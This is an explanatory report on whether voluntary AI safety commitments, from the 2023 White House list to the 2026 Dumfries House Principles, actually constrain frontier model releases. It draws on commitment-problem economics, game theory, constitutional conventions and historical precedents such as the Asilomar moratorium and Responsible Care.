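# Do voluntary safety commitments constrain the release of frontier AI models?

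## What AI developers have promised, and who can set the promises aside

Voluntary safety commitments are public promises by artificial intelligence (AI) companies to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, publish some of what they find and, in the strongest versions, hold back a model they cannot make safe. Governments in Washington, London and Seoul brokered several of the best-known commitments between 2023 and 2026. A British charity brokered another with the King's help, and the companies wrote the rest themselves. The developers include OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips the others use, has joined some of the commitments.

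When developers made the first of these promises, no federal law in the United States, where most of them are based, required them to show that a model was safe before selling it. Each company's leaders decided whether to release a model, and for the most part they still do. A promise's effect on that decision depends a good deal on its wording and on who gets to interpret it.

### The vocabulary

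A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Governments adopted the term "frontier" at the first international AI Safety Summit, in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, they resolved to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI and noted that common principles and codes of conduct might be useful.

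"Frontier" is an awkward term to base a promise on, because the frontier moves and a model can drop out of the category without changing. Commitments have also defined the term differently. The White House list of July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which it said included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 also cover models that match the most advanced ones. A developer that releases a model equal to a rival's best is therefore covered by the Seoul commitments, but not by a literal reading of the White House list.

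*General release* means making a model available to the public or to any paying customer. *Limited access* means the developer chooses who may use it, such as a few security firms or a government institute. *Internal use* means only the developer's own staff can use the model, though they may still use it for serious work, such as writing code for its successor. Drafters often write "deploy" without specifying which of these they mean. If a company promises not to deploy a dangerous model and then gives it to forty chosen customers, whether it has broken its promise depends on whether "deploy" includes limited access.

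Most large developers publish a *safety framework*, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous capability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. A typical threshold is the ability to give someone with basic scientific training real help towards a biological weapon. When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a *system card* (some developers call it a "model card"), which reports the model's capabilities, the tests and the safeguards. The system card is usually outsiders' main evidence that the tests took place.

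A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that no law required the developer to make. It is a form of *soft law*, which consists of written norms, such as codes, pledges and accords, that carry no legal penalty of their own. A *convention* is an unwritten or unenforced rule that people in a role follow because they regard it as binding and expect others to follow it. British monarchs, for example, assent to the bills that Parliament passes, although no statute requires them to. Either can exist without the other, since companies can sign a text that none of them treats as binding, or settle into a habit of restraint that nobody has written down.

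### The main instruments

The table lists the instruments by date. The company frameworks appear together under September 2023, the date of the first one, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Instrument | Terms on release | Who judges compliance | Who can change it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Testing before release and a public report on significant new models; no promise to hold a model back | Each company | No procedure; meant to last until regulation replaces it | No penalty |
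| Company safety frameworks (from September 2023) | Stronger safeguards or a halt at stated capability thresholds | The developer's staff and leaders, sometimes with outside testers | The developer, usually with its board's approval | No penalty in the framework itself; some statutes now add one |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Each company, against its own thresholds | Each company may change its approach if it publishes its reasons | No penalty |
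| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Press accounts stress internal controls and audit more than any release test | An external auditor and a board committee, with an overseer whom the president promised to name | The signatories, any of which can also walk away | No legal penalty |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm | Nobody in particular | The Ditchley Foundation, which published them | No enforcement mechanism |

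Seven companies agreed to the White House list, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), on 21 July of that year: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments:

1. to test models with inside and outside teams;
2. to share information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. to guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft;
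4. to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
5. to mark AI-generated sound and images;
6. to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
7. to give priority to research on social risks;
8. to build AI for large problems such as disease and climate change.

Only the testing and reporting commitments apply directly to a release, and neither specifies what a company must do about a bad result. A developer could find a serious danger, describe it in the public report, release the model the same day and still, arguably, comply with every commitment. The administration that brokered the commitments left office in January 2025. The drafters had assigned nobody to check compliance, though outside researchers have since scored the companies on their own initiative.

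The Seoul commitments go much further. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024 with the backing of 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, according to ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety*. More organisations had joined by February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI governance documents, summarises the text as three outcomes that companies are expected to reach on risk management, accountability and openness to outsiders.

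The clause that matters most for releases is in the risk management part of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". The clause covers both development and release, and the White House list contains nothing like it. ETCentric quotes a simpler version from Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, in which companies would not develop or deploy a model "if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

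The clause is weaker than her version, which sounds like an objective test. Each company sets "the thresholds" for itself, with input from its home government where appropriate, and judges whether its own safeguards have brought the risk below them. On outside scrutiny, the signatories promised only to explain how outsiders take part, if they do. They also reserved the right to change their approaches, provided they publish the changes and the reasons.

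Companies at Seoul also promised to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, in France in February 2025. Only a few companies had followed this practice before, but it was now expected of every signatory. The frameworks differ in detail but share a basic design. Staff test a model against the framework's thresholds and report the results to the company's leaders, who decide. If a framework allows the chief executive to reject the safety staff's advice, doing so breaks no promise. A company can also change a threshold or drop a safeguard without the agreement of any government or other signatory. California and New York have made parts of this practice law, so some breaches can lead to a fine.

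US President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human. The accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It involves more people in release decisions than the 2023 list did, but gives none of them legal power to stop a release. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", which is a fair description of soft law in general.

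The Dumfries House Principles are the newest of these texts and restrict releases the least. In September 2026, King Charles III met AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, at Dumfries House in Scotland. *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts discussions on international affairs, then developed ten principles in confidential talks with the participants and published them on 4 December. The second principle is that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, reports that this principle requires rigorous tests of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. As reported, the principle includes no rule for a model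 that fails those tests.

Ditchley says the principles frame "human values and limits against which we might judge our choices", as Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders get behind AI principles*. The people who make the choices therefore also judge them. Ditchley did not intend the principles as a system of regulation. In the same article, John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said engineers would still have to provide more, starting with clarity about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

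It is unclear whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, writes that the document has no list of signatories and no enforcement mechanism. Ditchley's own description fits Faisal's account better. Constantin reports that Ditchley named companies whose people had worked on the principles, which does not mean the companies signed them. A developer that ignored the principles next year could probably reply that it had never signed them.

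Reactions to the launch differed on whether this looseness is a fault. Hassabis valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Stuart Russell, president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, argued that companies cannot carry on as if they get to decide what happens, and he wants governments to act on the developers' own warnings, according to *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) in Ghana's The New Statesman. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, seems closer to Russell. He hopes that world leaders will ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, an Associated Press story published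 by WSOC-TV.

### Open breach, narrow reading and amendment

An *override* is a decision by those in charge to release a model against a commitment or an internal safety recommendation. Suppose a developer has signed the Seoul text, its new model crosses one of the developer's risk thresholds, and safeguards do not bring the risk back down. The developer's leaders would be overriding the commitment if they released the model anyway.

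Developers can commit an *open breach* by releasing a model against their promise without claiming that any reading of the promise allows it. Skipping a test that the company promised to run before release is also an open breach. Outsiders can spot an open breach more easily than other ways of overriding a promise, provided the developer publishes an honest system card. If the card comes late or leaves out a failed test, the breach may stay hidden for months.

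Developers can instead adopt a *narrow reading*, which leaves the text unchanged but interprets it so that it does not cover the case at hand. Under the Seoul clause, they might argue that an inconclusive test means the model never crossed the threshold, that mitigations *can* be applied even if engineers won't apply them until next month, or that giving access to chosen customers is not deployment. Some arguments like these are sound, because the promises were written for models that did not yet exist and need interpretation. But the developer interpreting them also gains from the release. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access like an employee's, could check the interpretation, but the Seoul text does not require one.

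Vague wording makes narrow readings easier. The fifth Dumfries principle, for example, is headed "Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate". ABC Color tied it to decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or liberty. The Associated Press story that WSOC-TV carried took it to mean that humans must always be in control of the technology. A company in a hurry to release a frontier model will presumably prefer the first reading, under which the principle hardly bears on the release. The second reading might rule out releasing a model that its makers cannot reliably control.

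The remaining route is *amendment*, in which the leaders change the promise until the release complies with it. The Seoul signatories left themselves free to amend their promises, and Anthropic did so when it rewrote its own framework in February 2026. Amendment can be reasonable, because later evidence may not support the fear behind an early threshold. Timing helps show whether an amendment is reasonable. A developer that raises a threshold a year before any model comes near it has probably changed its mind about the risk. Raising it in the week after a finished model failed the test has much the same effect as openly breaking the promise.

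A *conditional commitment* is harder to classify because it applies only if something else is true, usually that rivals show similar restraint. A developer that releases a model after the condition has failed is not setting the commitment aside. But its leaders decide whether the condition has failed, and they can interpret a rival's conduct in their own favor, just as they can with a threshold.

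## Why an unenforced promise can bind, and when it stops binding

### The commitment problem

Company leaders usually have good reasons to promise restraint. The promise may help them hire researchers who worry about the technology, reassure customers, or persuade legislators to delay regulation. By the time a model is ready, the company has received most of those benefits, and holding the model back would cost it money. Economists call this the commitment problem.

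In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim would gladly promise silence, but both men know that once he is free he will have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling suggests that the victim confess something the kidnapper could use for blackmail. This makes the victim vulnerable, so the kidnapper can believe his promise and release him.

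*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that the problem also affects a government with good intentions and accurate information. Suppose a government wants no houses on a flood plain, but would build dams and levees to protect any houses already there. It can announce that it will never build dams or levees, but people who know it would protect them will ignore the announcement and build houses there, and the government will then build the levees. The government has made the best available choice at each point and still ends up with the houses it didn't want.

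Kydland and Prescott also gave a general version with two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in the two periods, x₁ and x₂ the public's decisions, and S a measure of how well society does. The public looks ahead, so x₁ depends partly on what people expect π₂ to be. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as fixed, and its best choice satisfies:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

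A government that could bind itself at the start would also count the effect of π₂ on what people do in the first period. Its condition has an extra term:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂x₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the value of influencing people's expectations. It disappears if expectations don't affect people's earlier decisions, or if those decisions don't affect S. Otherwise, the government does better by binding itself.

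For an AI developer, π₂ is the decision to release a model, and x₁ includes a researcher's decision to join the company or a legislature's decision to hold off on regulation. A leader who decides on release day treats those earlier decisions as settled. If the researcher and the legislators had foreseen this, they would have ignored the promise, and the developer would have lost the benefits it wanted. A leader who keeps complete freedom of action can therefore do worse by her own standards. The argument depends on other people's foresight, because a developer dealing with trusting people can collect the benefits and then break its word, at least once.

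Kydland and Prescott argued that policymakers should follow rules because no mechanism makes later policymakers consider how their choices affect earlier expectations, not because policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, treats commitment as the essential difference between a rule and discretion. By that standard, leaders who can rewrite a safety framework on release day still have discretion, however strict its wording.

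The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, in a 1991 essay on government commitment, distinguished two kinds of credible promise. A promise has *motivational* credibility if the person who made it will still want to keep it when the time comes, and *imperative* credibility if she cannot break it, because someone will force her to comply or has taken the choice away from her. A developer's promise would have imperative credibility if an outside body could legally veto the developer's releases. None of the voluntary commitments described so far creates such a veto, so they mostly depend on leaders still wanting to comply. One way to preserve that motivation is to ensure that breaking the promise would leave them worse off. Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives the same advice for economic policy, arguing that a promise lacks credibility unless future policymakers would be worse off for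 going back on it.

### When keeping a promise pays

A simple illustration, with invented figures, shows how expensive a breach has to be. Let G be what a developer gains by releasing a model now instead of complying with its promise. Let C be the cost to the developer if outsiders detect the breach, and p the chance that they do. A leader who cares only about the company's expected gain keeps the promise if:

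p × C > G

Suppose G is $500m and C is $1bn. If p is 0.3, the expected cost of a breach is $300m, which is less than G, so the leader releases the model. If p is 0.6, the expected cost is $600m, which is more than G, so she holds it back. The promise binds once p exceeds 0.5.

Everyone will know that the release happened, so detection here means that outsiders recognise it as a breach. A leader with a plausible narrow reading of the promise can lower p without hiding anything, because some of the people who might have punished her will accept that reading.

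Better detection cannot make the promise bind when the model is worth more than C. If the model is worth $1.2bn to the developer and C is $1bn, the leader releases it even if she is certain that outsiders will detect the breach. Delaying the penalty also weakens the promise. Suppose p is 0.6, but the $1bn cost arrives two years later and the leader discounts future money at 20% a year. The cost is then worth about $694m to her today, which makes the expected cost about $417m instead of $600m. She therefore releases a model worth between those two amounts, although she would have held it back if the penalty had been immediate.

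The penalty for breaking a safety commitment depends on who can punish the developer and whether they will. Customers can leave, employees can resign, and legislators can pass the law that the promise was meant to make unnecessary. People who disapprove but keep paying for the product add very little to the penalty.

### Rivals and the leader's horizon

A rival can also punish a breach by abandoning its own restraint. Game theorists model this situation as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In the second illustration, two developers each either release a risky model or hold it back. The numbers measure how well each developer does.

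| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 for each (R) | 0 for the developer, 5 for the rival |
| Developer releases | 5 for the developer (T), 0 for the rival | 1 for each (P) |

If the developers face this choice only once, each does better by releasing, whatever the other does. Both therefore release and get a payoff of 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had released.

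They can do better if they face the same choice again and again. Suppose each holds back until the other releases a risky model, and after that releases in every period. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be the weight a leader gives to the next period compared with this one. A leader with a δ of 0.6 values a payoff of 10 next period as much as 6 now. Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Releasing now brings T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good if:

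δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A leader with a discount factor of 0.6 holds back, because holding back is worth 7.5 to her and releasing is worth 6.5. If she also has a 25% chance of leaving her job before each new period and doesn't care what happens to the company afterwards, her effective discount factor falls to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, which is below the threshold. Holding back is now worth about 5.45 and releasing about 5.82, so she releases, even though the company, its rival and the payoffs haven't changed. In this example, she releases if her chance of leaving is above about 17%.

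A larger payoff from releasing alone has a similar effect. If it is 7 instead of 5, the threshold rises to about 0.67, and even a leader who is sure to stay will release. The argument for restraint fails entirely if a leader believes that the first developer to reach some level of capability will stay ahead for good, because she then expects no later rounds in which a rival could punish her.

Passing the threshold makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two patient developers that each expect the other to release will both release, and neither can do better by holding back alone. Restraint also requires each developer to see what the other is doing, which is easy with a general release and much harder with internal use.

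Kreps (1990), in *Corporate culture and economic theory*, suggested why a leader's departure need not matter so much. A set of notes on his chapter, titled *Kreps (1990)* (2010), describes a buyer who decides whether to trust a seller, and a seller who decides whether to honor or abuse that trust. A seller who is about to leave would normally abuse it. Kreps attached the reputation to the firm's name instead of to the person. The seller buys the name when he arrives and can sell it for the same price when he leaves if he hasn't abused buyers' trust, so he has a reason to behave well even in his last week.

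In the second illustration, the leader might keep shares when she leaves. Suppose her successor carries on in the same way and she still receives a fixed fraction of the company's earnings. She will hold back the release if those payments are at least about 27% of what she would have received by staying. Kreps's reply therefore works without full ownership, but only if the shares' value depends on keeping the promise. If investors reward a quick release and ignore the breach, her shares give her another reason to release.

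According to Business Record's *University Research*, business school researchers later found, in both theory and experiments, that separating owners from managers can help a firm protect its long-run reputation. They also found that firms are more likely to cheat if they know they can reform afterwards, and even more likely when the owners run the firm themselves. A founder who controls an AI company may therefore plan for the long term and still expect to repair the damage from a broken commitment later, with an apology and a new safety policy.

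### Conventions and the sense of being bound

Some leaders keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit them, because they think they ought to. Philosophers and constitutional lawyers have tried to explain how an unenforced rule gains such authority.

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) defines a convention as a regularity in how people act in a recurring situation, where nearly everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. Most drivers in Britain keep left without any threat of punishment, for example, because anyone who switches sides alone will probably crash. Lewis's account would explain why developers report results on the same public tests, which lets readers compare models. It is less useful for explaining restraint, because in any single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that expects its rival to hold back does better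 by releasing. Restraint therefore needs a threat of later retaliation or a sense of duty.

The British constitutional lawyer Sir Ivor Jennings paid more attention to duty. To decide whether a political practice is a convention, he looked for three things:

1. precedents for the practice;
2. a belief, among the people who set those precedents, that a rule bound them;
3. a reason for the rule.

In *Resolution to amend the Constitution* (1981), the Supreme Court of Canada relied on this test when only two of the ten provinces supported the federal government's plan to change the constitution. The judges found that convention required substantial provincial consent, although the law did not. They left any penalty for a breach to the political process.

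A convention differs from a habit because people believe the convention binds them. *Are Constitutional Norms Legal Norms?* (2006) takes this distinction from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who contrasted a people that habitually obeys a dead king's eldest son with one that accepts a rule that he succeeds. In *Conventions in Court*, Vermeule (2013) uses the Thanksgiving turkey pardon as an example of a habit. American presidents do it every year, but no sensible person would be outraged if one stopped.

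Vermeule also distinguishes a thin sense of obligation from a thick one. Officials with a thin sense follow the rule because they fear retaliation or public anger, while those with a thick sense follow it because they believe political morality requires it. Outsiders struggle to tell the two groups apart, since an official who fears only the backlash can claim to be acting on principle. Vermeule adds that this pretence would be pointless if nobody were sincere.

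The first illustration can be extended to include a thick sense of obligation. M is the amount of the company's gain that a leader would give up to avoid breaking her word, even if nobody found out. She keeps the promise if p × C + M > G. In the original figures, with p at 0.3, p × C was $200m less than G, so M would have to be more than $200m for her to keep it.

Jennings's test also applies to publishing a system card when a model is released. There are many precedents, since major releases now normally include one. A missing card counts against the practice, but the developer's response also matters. A company that says the card is on its way, or that the model was too minor to need one, accepts that there is a rule. If a company stopped publishing cards and saw no need to explain, that would be much stronger evidence that no convention exists.

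It is hard to tell whether a developer feels bound by its promises. A company may publish a system card only because the impressive test results it often includes can help sell the model. Where California or New York law now requires some of the same information, the company may only be obeying the law. Unflattering results, such as a failed safety test, are better evidence because reporting them does little for sales. If a developer regularly reported such failures where no law required it, that would suggest its staff feel bound.

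The rule has a clear reason, which is that outsiders have little other evidence of a developer's tests. System cards therefore do well on precedent and reason, and arguably well enough on belief. But the convention would cover only publication, not the decision to release. A convention of holding back dangerous models would need its own precedents, which are bound to be rarer because the question of holding a model back doesn't arise for most releases.

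Precedents may not be essential, however. *Amendment and Patriation* (1981), a Canadian discussion of the same constitutional dispute, argues that people can also create a convention by meeting and agreeing "we think this is the rule". On this view, the companies may have created a convention against releasing models above their risk thresholds as soon as they signed the Seoul commitments. Many constitutional scholars would disagree because they think conventions grow only out of practice. A signature is some evidence that a company accepts a rule, but its behavior when the rule conflicts with its interests is stronger evidence.

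Vermeule rejects the third part of Jennings's test. He argues that people need rules because they disagree about the reasons for them, so a convention cannot depend on their agreeing that the reason is good. This seems right as a description of how conventions work. A developer that thinks the fear of biological weapons is exaggerated can still feel bound by an industry rule about testing for that risk. But the reason still helps to interpret the rule. If a system card is meant to let outsiders judge a model before they rely on it, a card published six weeks after release mostly fails to do that, even if the promise gave no deadline.

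### Why developers choose soft commitments

Developers could make their promises harder to break. Guzman (2003) describes three ways to do this in agreements between states: making the agreement a formal treaty, requiring the parties to settle disputes through a set procedure, and monitoring compliance. Each gives the parties more to lose by breaking the agreement. Developers could use contracts, arbitration and outside inspectors in much the same way.

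The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal explained in 2000 why states and other actors often prefer softer agreements. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) describes their scheme as having three dimensions: how precise the rules are, how strongly they oblige the parties, and how much authority the parties delegate to someone else. An agreement can be hard on one dimension and soft on another. The Seoul text, for example, is fairly precise about when a company must hold a model back but delegates nothing, while the White House accord of September 2026 delegates some of the checking to an auditor.

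Abbott and Snidal found that soft law makes it easier for parties to agree, compromise despite different aims, keep more control, and adjust their approach as they learn more. That flexibility matters a great deal in AI, because a company that set a precise threshold in 2023 was guessing about models that nobody had built. A binding promise might have tied it to a bad guess. Choosing a soft commitment is therefore not in itself a sign of bad faith.

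The flexibility of a voluntary commitment also suits a company that expects to break it. Shaffer and Pollack report Guzman's view that states choose soft law to reduce the damage to their reputation if they later violate it. They also argue that states sometimes use soft law to undermine existing hard law. Their evidence concerns governments, but a developer could try something similar by signing a voluntary accord to weaken the case for a statute. If legislators then lost interest, the developer would risk less by breaking its promise than if they kept a bill ready as a threat.

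Soft commitments also make compliance figures hard to interpret, because a promise constrains a release only if the developer would have acted differently without it. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states often comply with agreements because they agreed only to what they would have done anyway. The same could be true of AI companies, since they choose their own promises.

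### The conditions under which a promise should hold

Taken together, these theories suggest six conditions that help an unenforced promise survive a tempting release:

1. *Clear terms.* Kydland and Prescott preferred simple rules that make it obvious when a policymaker departs from them. Such promises may be hard to get. Opinio Juris' *Why Isn’t There More Soft Law?* (2008) discusses why states often sign vague treaties instead of making clear but non-binding promises, and suggests that they would rather make a promise more formal than more precise. If AI companies are like states in this respect, a grand signing ceremony says little about how clear the text will be.

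2. *Visible breach.* Outsiders need to know what the developer's tests found as well as what it released. An embedded evaluator could tell them, provided the developer lets the evaluator speak publicly. Breaches during internal use will usually be the hardest to see.

3. *A cost to breach.* Somebody has to be able and willing to punish the developer, preferably soon. Leaders must also be unable to escape the cost by quickly rewriting the promise. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress might let new economic rules take effect only after two years. Two years is a very long time in AI, but even a delay of a few months would stop a company from raising a threshold in the week its model crossed it.

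4. *Long horizons.* Leaders need to expect to be around for the consequences, or to own something that loses value if they break the promise. Neither helps much if they believe that one release could settle the race.

5. *Rivals who reciprocate.* A promise that is affordable while rivals hold back can become very expensive once they stop. Each developer needs to see its rivals' restraint and believe that its own breach would end it.

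6. *People inside who treat the rule as binding.* They may refuse to go along with a breach that would pay. They also know about test results that outsiders never see, so they can raise the chance of detection.

A promise can hold even when some of the six are missing. A leader with a strong enough sense of duty will keep a promise that nobody else can check, and a company that gains little from a release can keep its promise without its rivals' cooperation. But visibility and penalties deter a breach only in combination. In the first illustration, the leader multiplies the chance of detection, p, by the penalty, C, so if either is zero, the other has no effect.

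## What happened to unenforced restraint in other fields

American presidents, molecular biologists, chemical companies and nuclear utilities have all at times restrained themselves when no law required it. Their experience offers a rough test of the six conditions, but only the chemical industry has produced enough data for a statistical test.

### The two-term presidency

The US Constitution originally gave presidents a four-year term and set no limit on the number of terms. George Washington left office after two, in 1797. He wanted an orderly handover to prevent anything like rule by a king, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Twenty-Second Amendment Timeline*, but newspaper attacks had also made him anxious to go home. Little writes in an article for History.com that Washington made it clear he would have run again if he had felt needed.

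Thomas Jefferson did more to turn Washington's retirement into a rule. In January 1805 he wrote to John Taylor, a political ally, that he would follow Washington's example (Vanderbilt University, 2014). He expected that after a few more precedents, habit would hinder any president who tried to stay longer. He also worried that a third term would give presidents too much power. By Jennings's test, Washington supplied a precedent, and Jefferson added the belief in a rule and the reason for it.

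Any president who could win a nomination and an election could override the two-term convention, so party rivals and voters held it in place. It lasted more than 140 years, but presidents seldom tested it. In *Presidential Terms and Tenure*, a Congressional Research Service report, Neale (2009) counts only 7 of the 31 presidents up to 1933 who served two consecutive terms. He adds that at least four presidents before Franklin Roosevelt were tempted by a third.

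One of them, Ulysses S. Grant, was open to running again near the end of his second term, but scandals in his administration and deep resistance to a third term led him to retire, according to The Conversation's *A third term for the Clintons*. He sought the Republican nomination in 1880 and lost it. Theodore Roosevelt had served most of William McKinley's second term and one of his own, and had promised in 1904 not to run again. When he ran in 1912, he said he had meant only a third consecutive term. An AI developer might try a similarly narrow reading of its commitments. The Republicans refused to nominate Roosevelt, and he lost as the candidate of a new party. It is hard to say how much the convention contributed to either defeat, since the scandals also counted against Grant and Roosevelt had split his party.

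Franklin Roosevelt openly broke the convention in 1940, with Europe at war, and won 449 of the 531 electoral votes. His share of the popular vote fell from about 61% in 1936 to about 55%, so the breach may have lost him some support, but not nearly enough to defeat him. In terms of the earlier illustration, p was 1 and C was too small. He won a fourth term in 1944.

Congress approved the Twenty-second Amendment in 1947, and the states finished ratifying it in 1951. PBS's *Why does the U.S. have presidential term limits* points out that the two-term tradition became constitutional law the first time a president violated it. The law came too late to affect Roosevelt, who had died in office. Making the limit law hasn't stopped people from looking for narrow readings of it either. Fortune (2025) reported that Donald Trump had alluded to "arcane legal arguments" in suggesting that he could seek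 a third term.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. A group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg feared that some of the new combinations might be dangerous. In 1974 the group published an appeal in *Science* and *Nature* asking researchers everywhere to pause experiments with animal tumor viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Time's *Doomsday* describes the appeal as the first such self-policing by scientists since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data.

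Biologists seem to have observed the pause, though no one could punish a laboratory for ignoring it. It covered only a few kinds of experiment. The people who called for it meant it to be short, and they did this sort of work themselves, so they were giving something up too. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, with lawyers and journalists present, to decide whether to lift it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they concluded, though not unanimously, that research should resume under strict guidelines.

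The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had already set up an advisory committee on recombinant DNA in October 1974, and the committee first met in San Francisco immediately after Asilomar. The NIH issued guidelines in June 1976 and made compliance a condition of its grants, so a university biologist who broke the rules risked losing the money that paid for her laboratory. The rules did not apply to companies that took no NIH money.

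Scientists also had reason to fear restrictions tighter than the NIH guidelines. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that on the day the NIH issued them, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, debated a total ban on recombinant DNA research, which would have stopped the work at Harvard and MIT. According to the same article, the NIH relaxed its rules over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the dangers failed to appear. This was a reasonable amendment because the evidence came before the change.

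The moratorium came before most of the commercial investment. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the pause was still in force, and Genentech, the first company built on it, opened in 1976. For most laboratories in 1974, keeping the promise meant postponing some experiments for a few months, knowing that competing laboratories were probably doing the same. It is much less certain that the same people would have paused five years later, with investors waiting for a product.

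### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry made broader promises and had far more to lose by keeping them. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade body with about 180 members, adopted the Responsible Care program and made participation a condition of membership.

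Members accepted ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. For example, the codes required a company to keep reducing its waste but let it choose how much and how. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but never did so in the programme's first decade.

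*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether joining Responsible Care made companies cleaner. The study used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which US factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. Its sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to roughly 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms took part in the program in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

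A simple total of pounds emitted would have been misleading, because the chemicals differ so much in toxicity. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by dividing one by its "reportable quantity", the size of accidental spill that triggers an emergency response. A pound of arsenic, with a reportable quantity of one pound, counts for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry in each year, they then estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit, and compared this with what it did emit:

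relative emissions = E − E*

Here E is the facility's weighted emissions and E* is the amount predicted from its size and branch of industry. A firm's score is the average of these differences across its facilities, after they are put on a common scale, with larger facilities given more weight. A firm improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

Firms that joined polluted more for their size and sector than firms that stayed out. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen" that made good and bad companies look alike to outsiders, reducing the pressure on the bad ones.

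King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than non-members, but they are more confident that membership did not speed up improvement. When they compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That method can only detect a change in the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it would probably miss all but a large effect. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

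Total emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the decade. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credited public pressure and more efficient production. The comparison with non-members shows that members' falling emissions were not enough evidence that the promise worked. Few AI commitments allow a similar comparison, because nearly all the leading developers have signed them.

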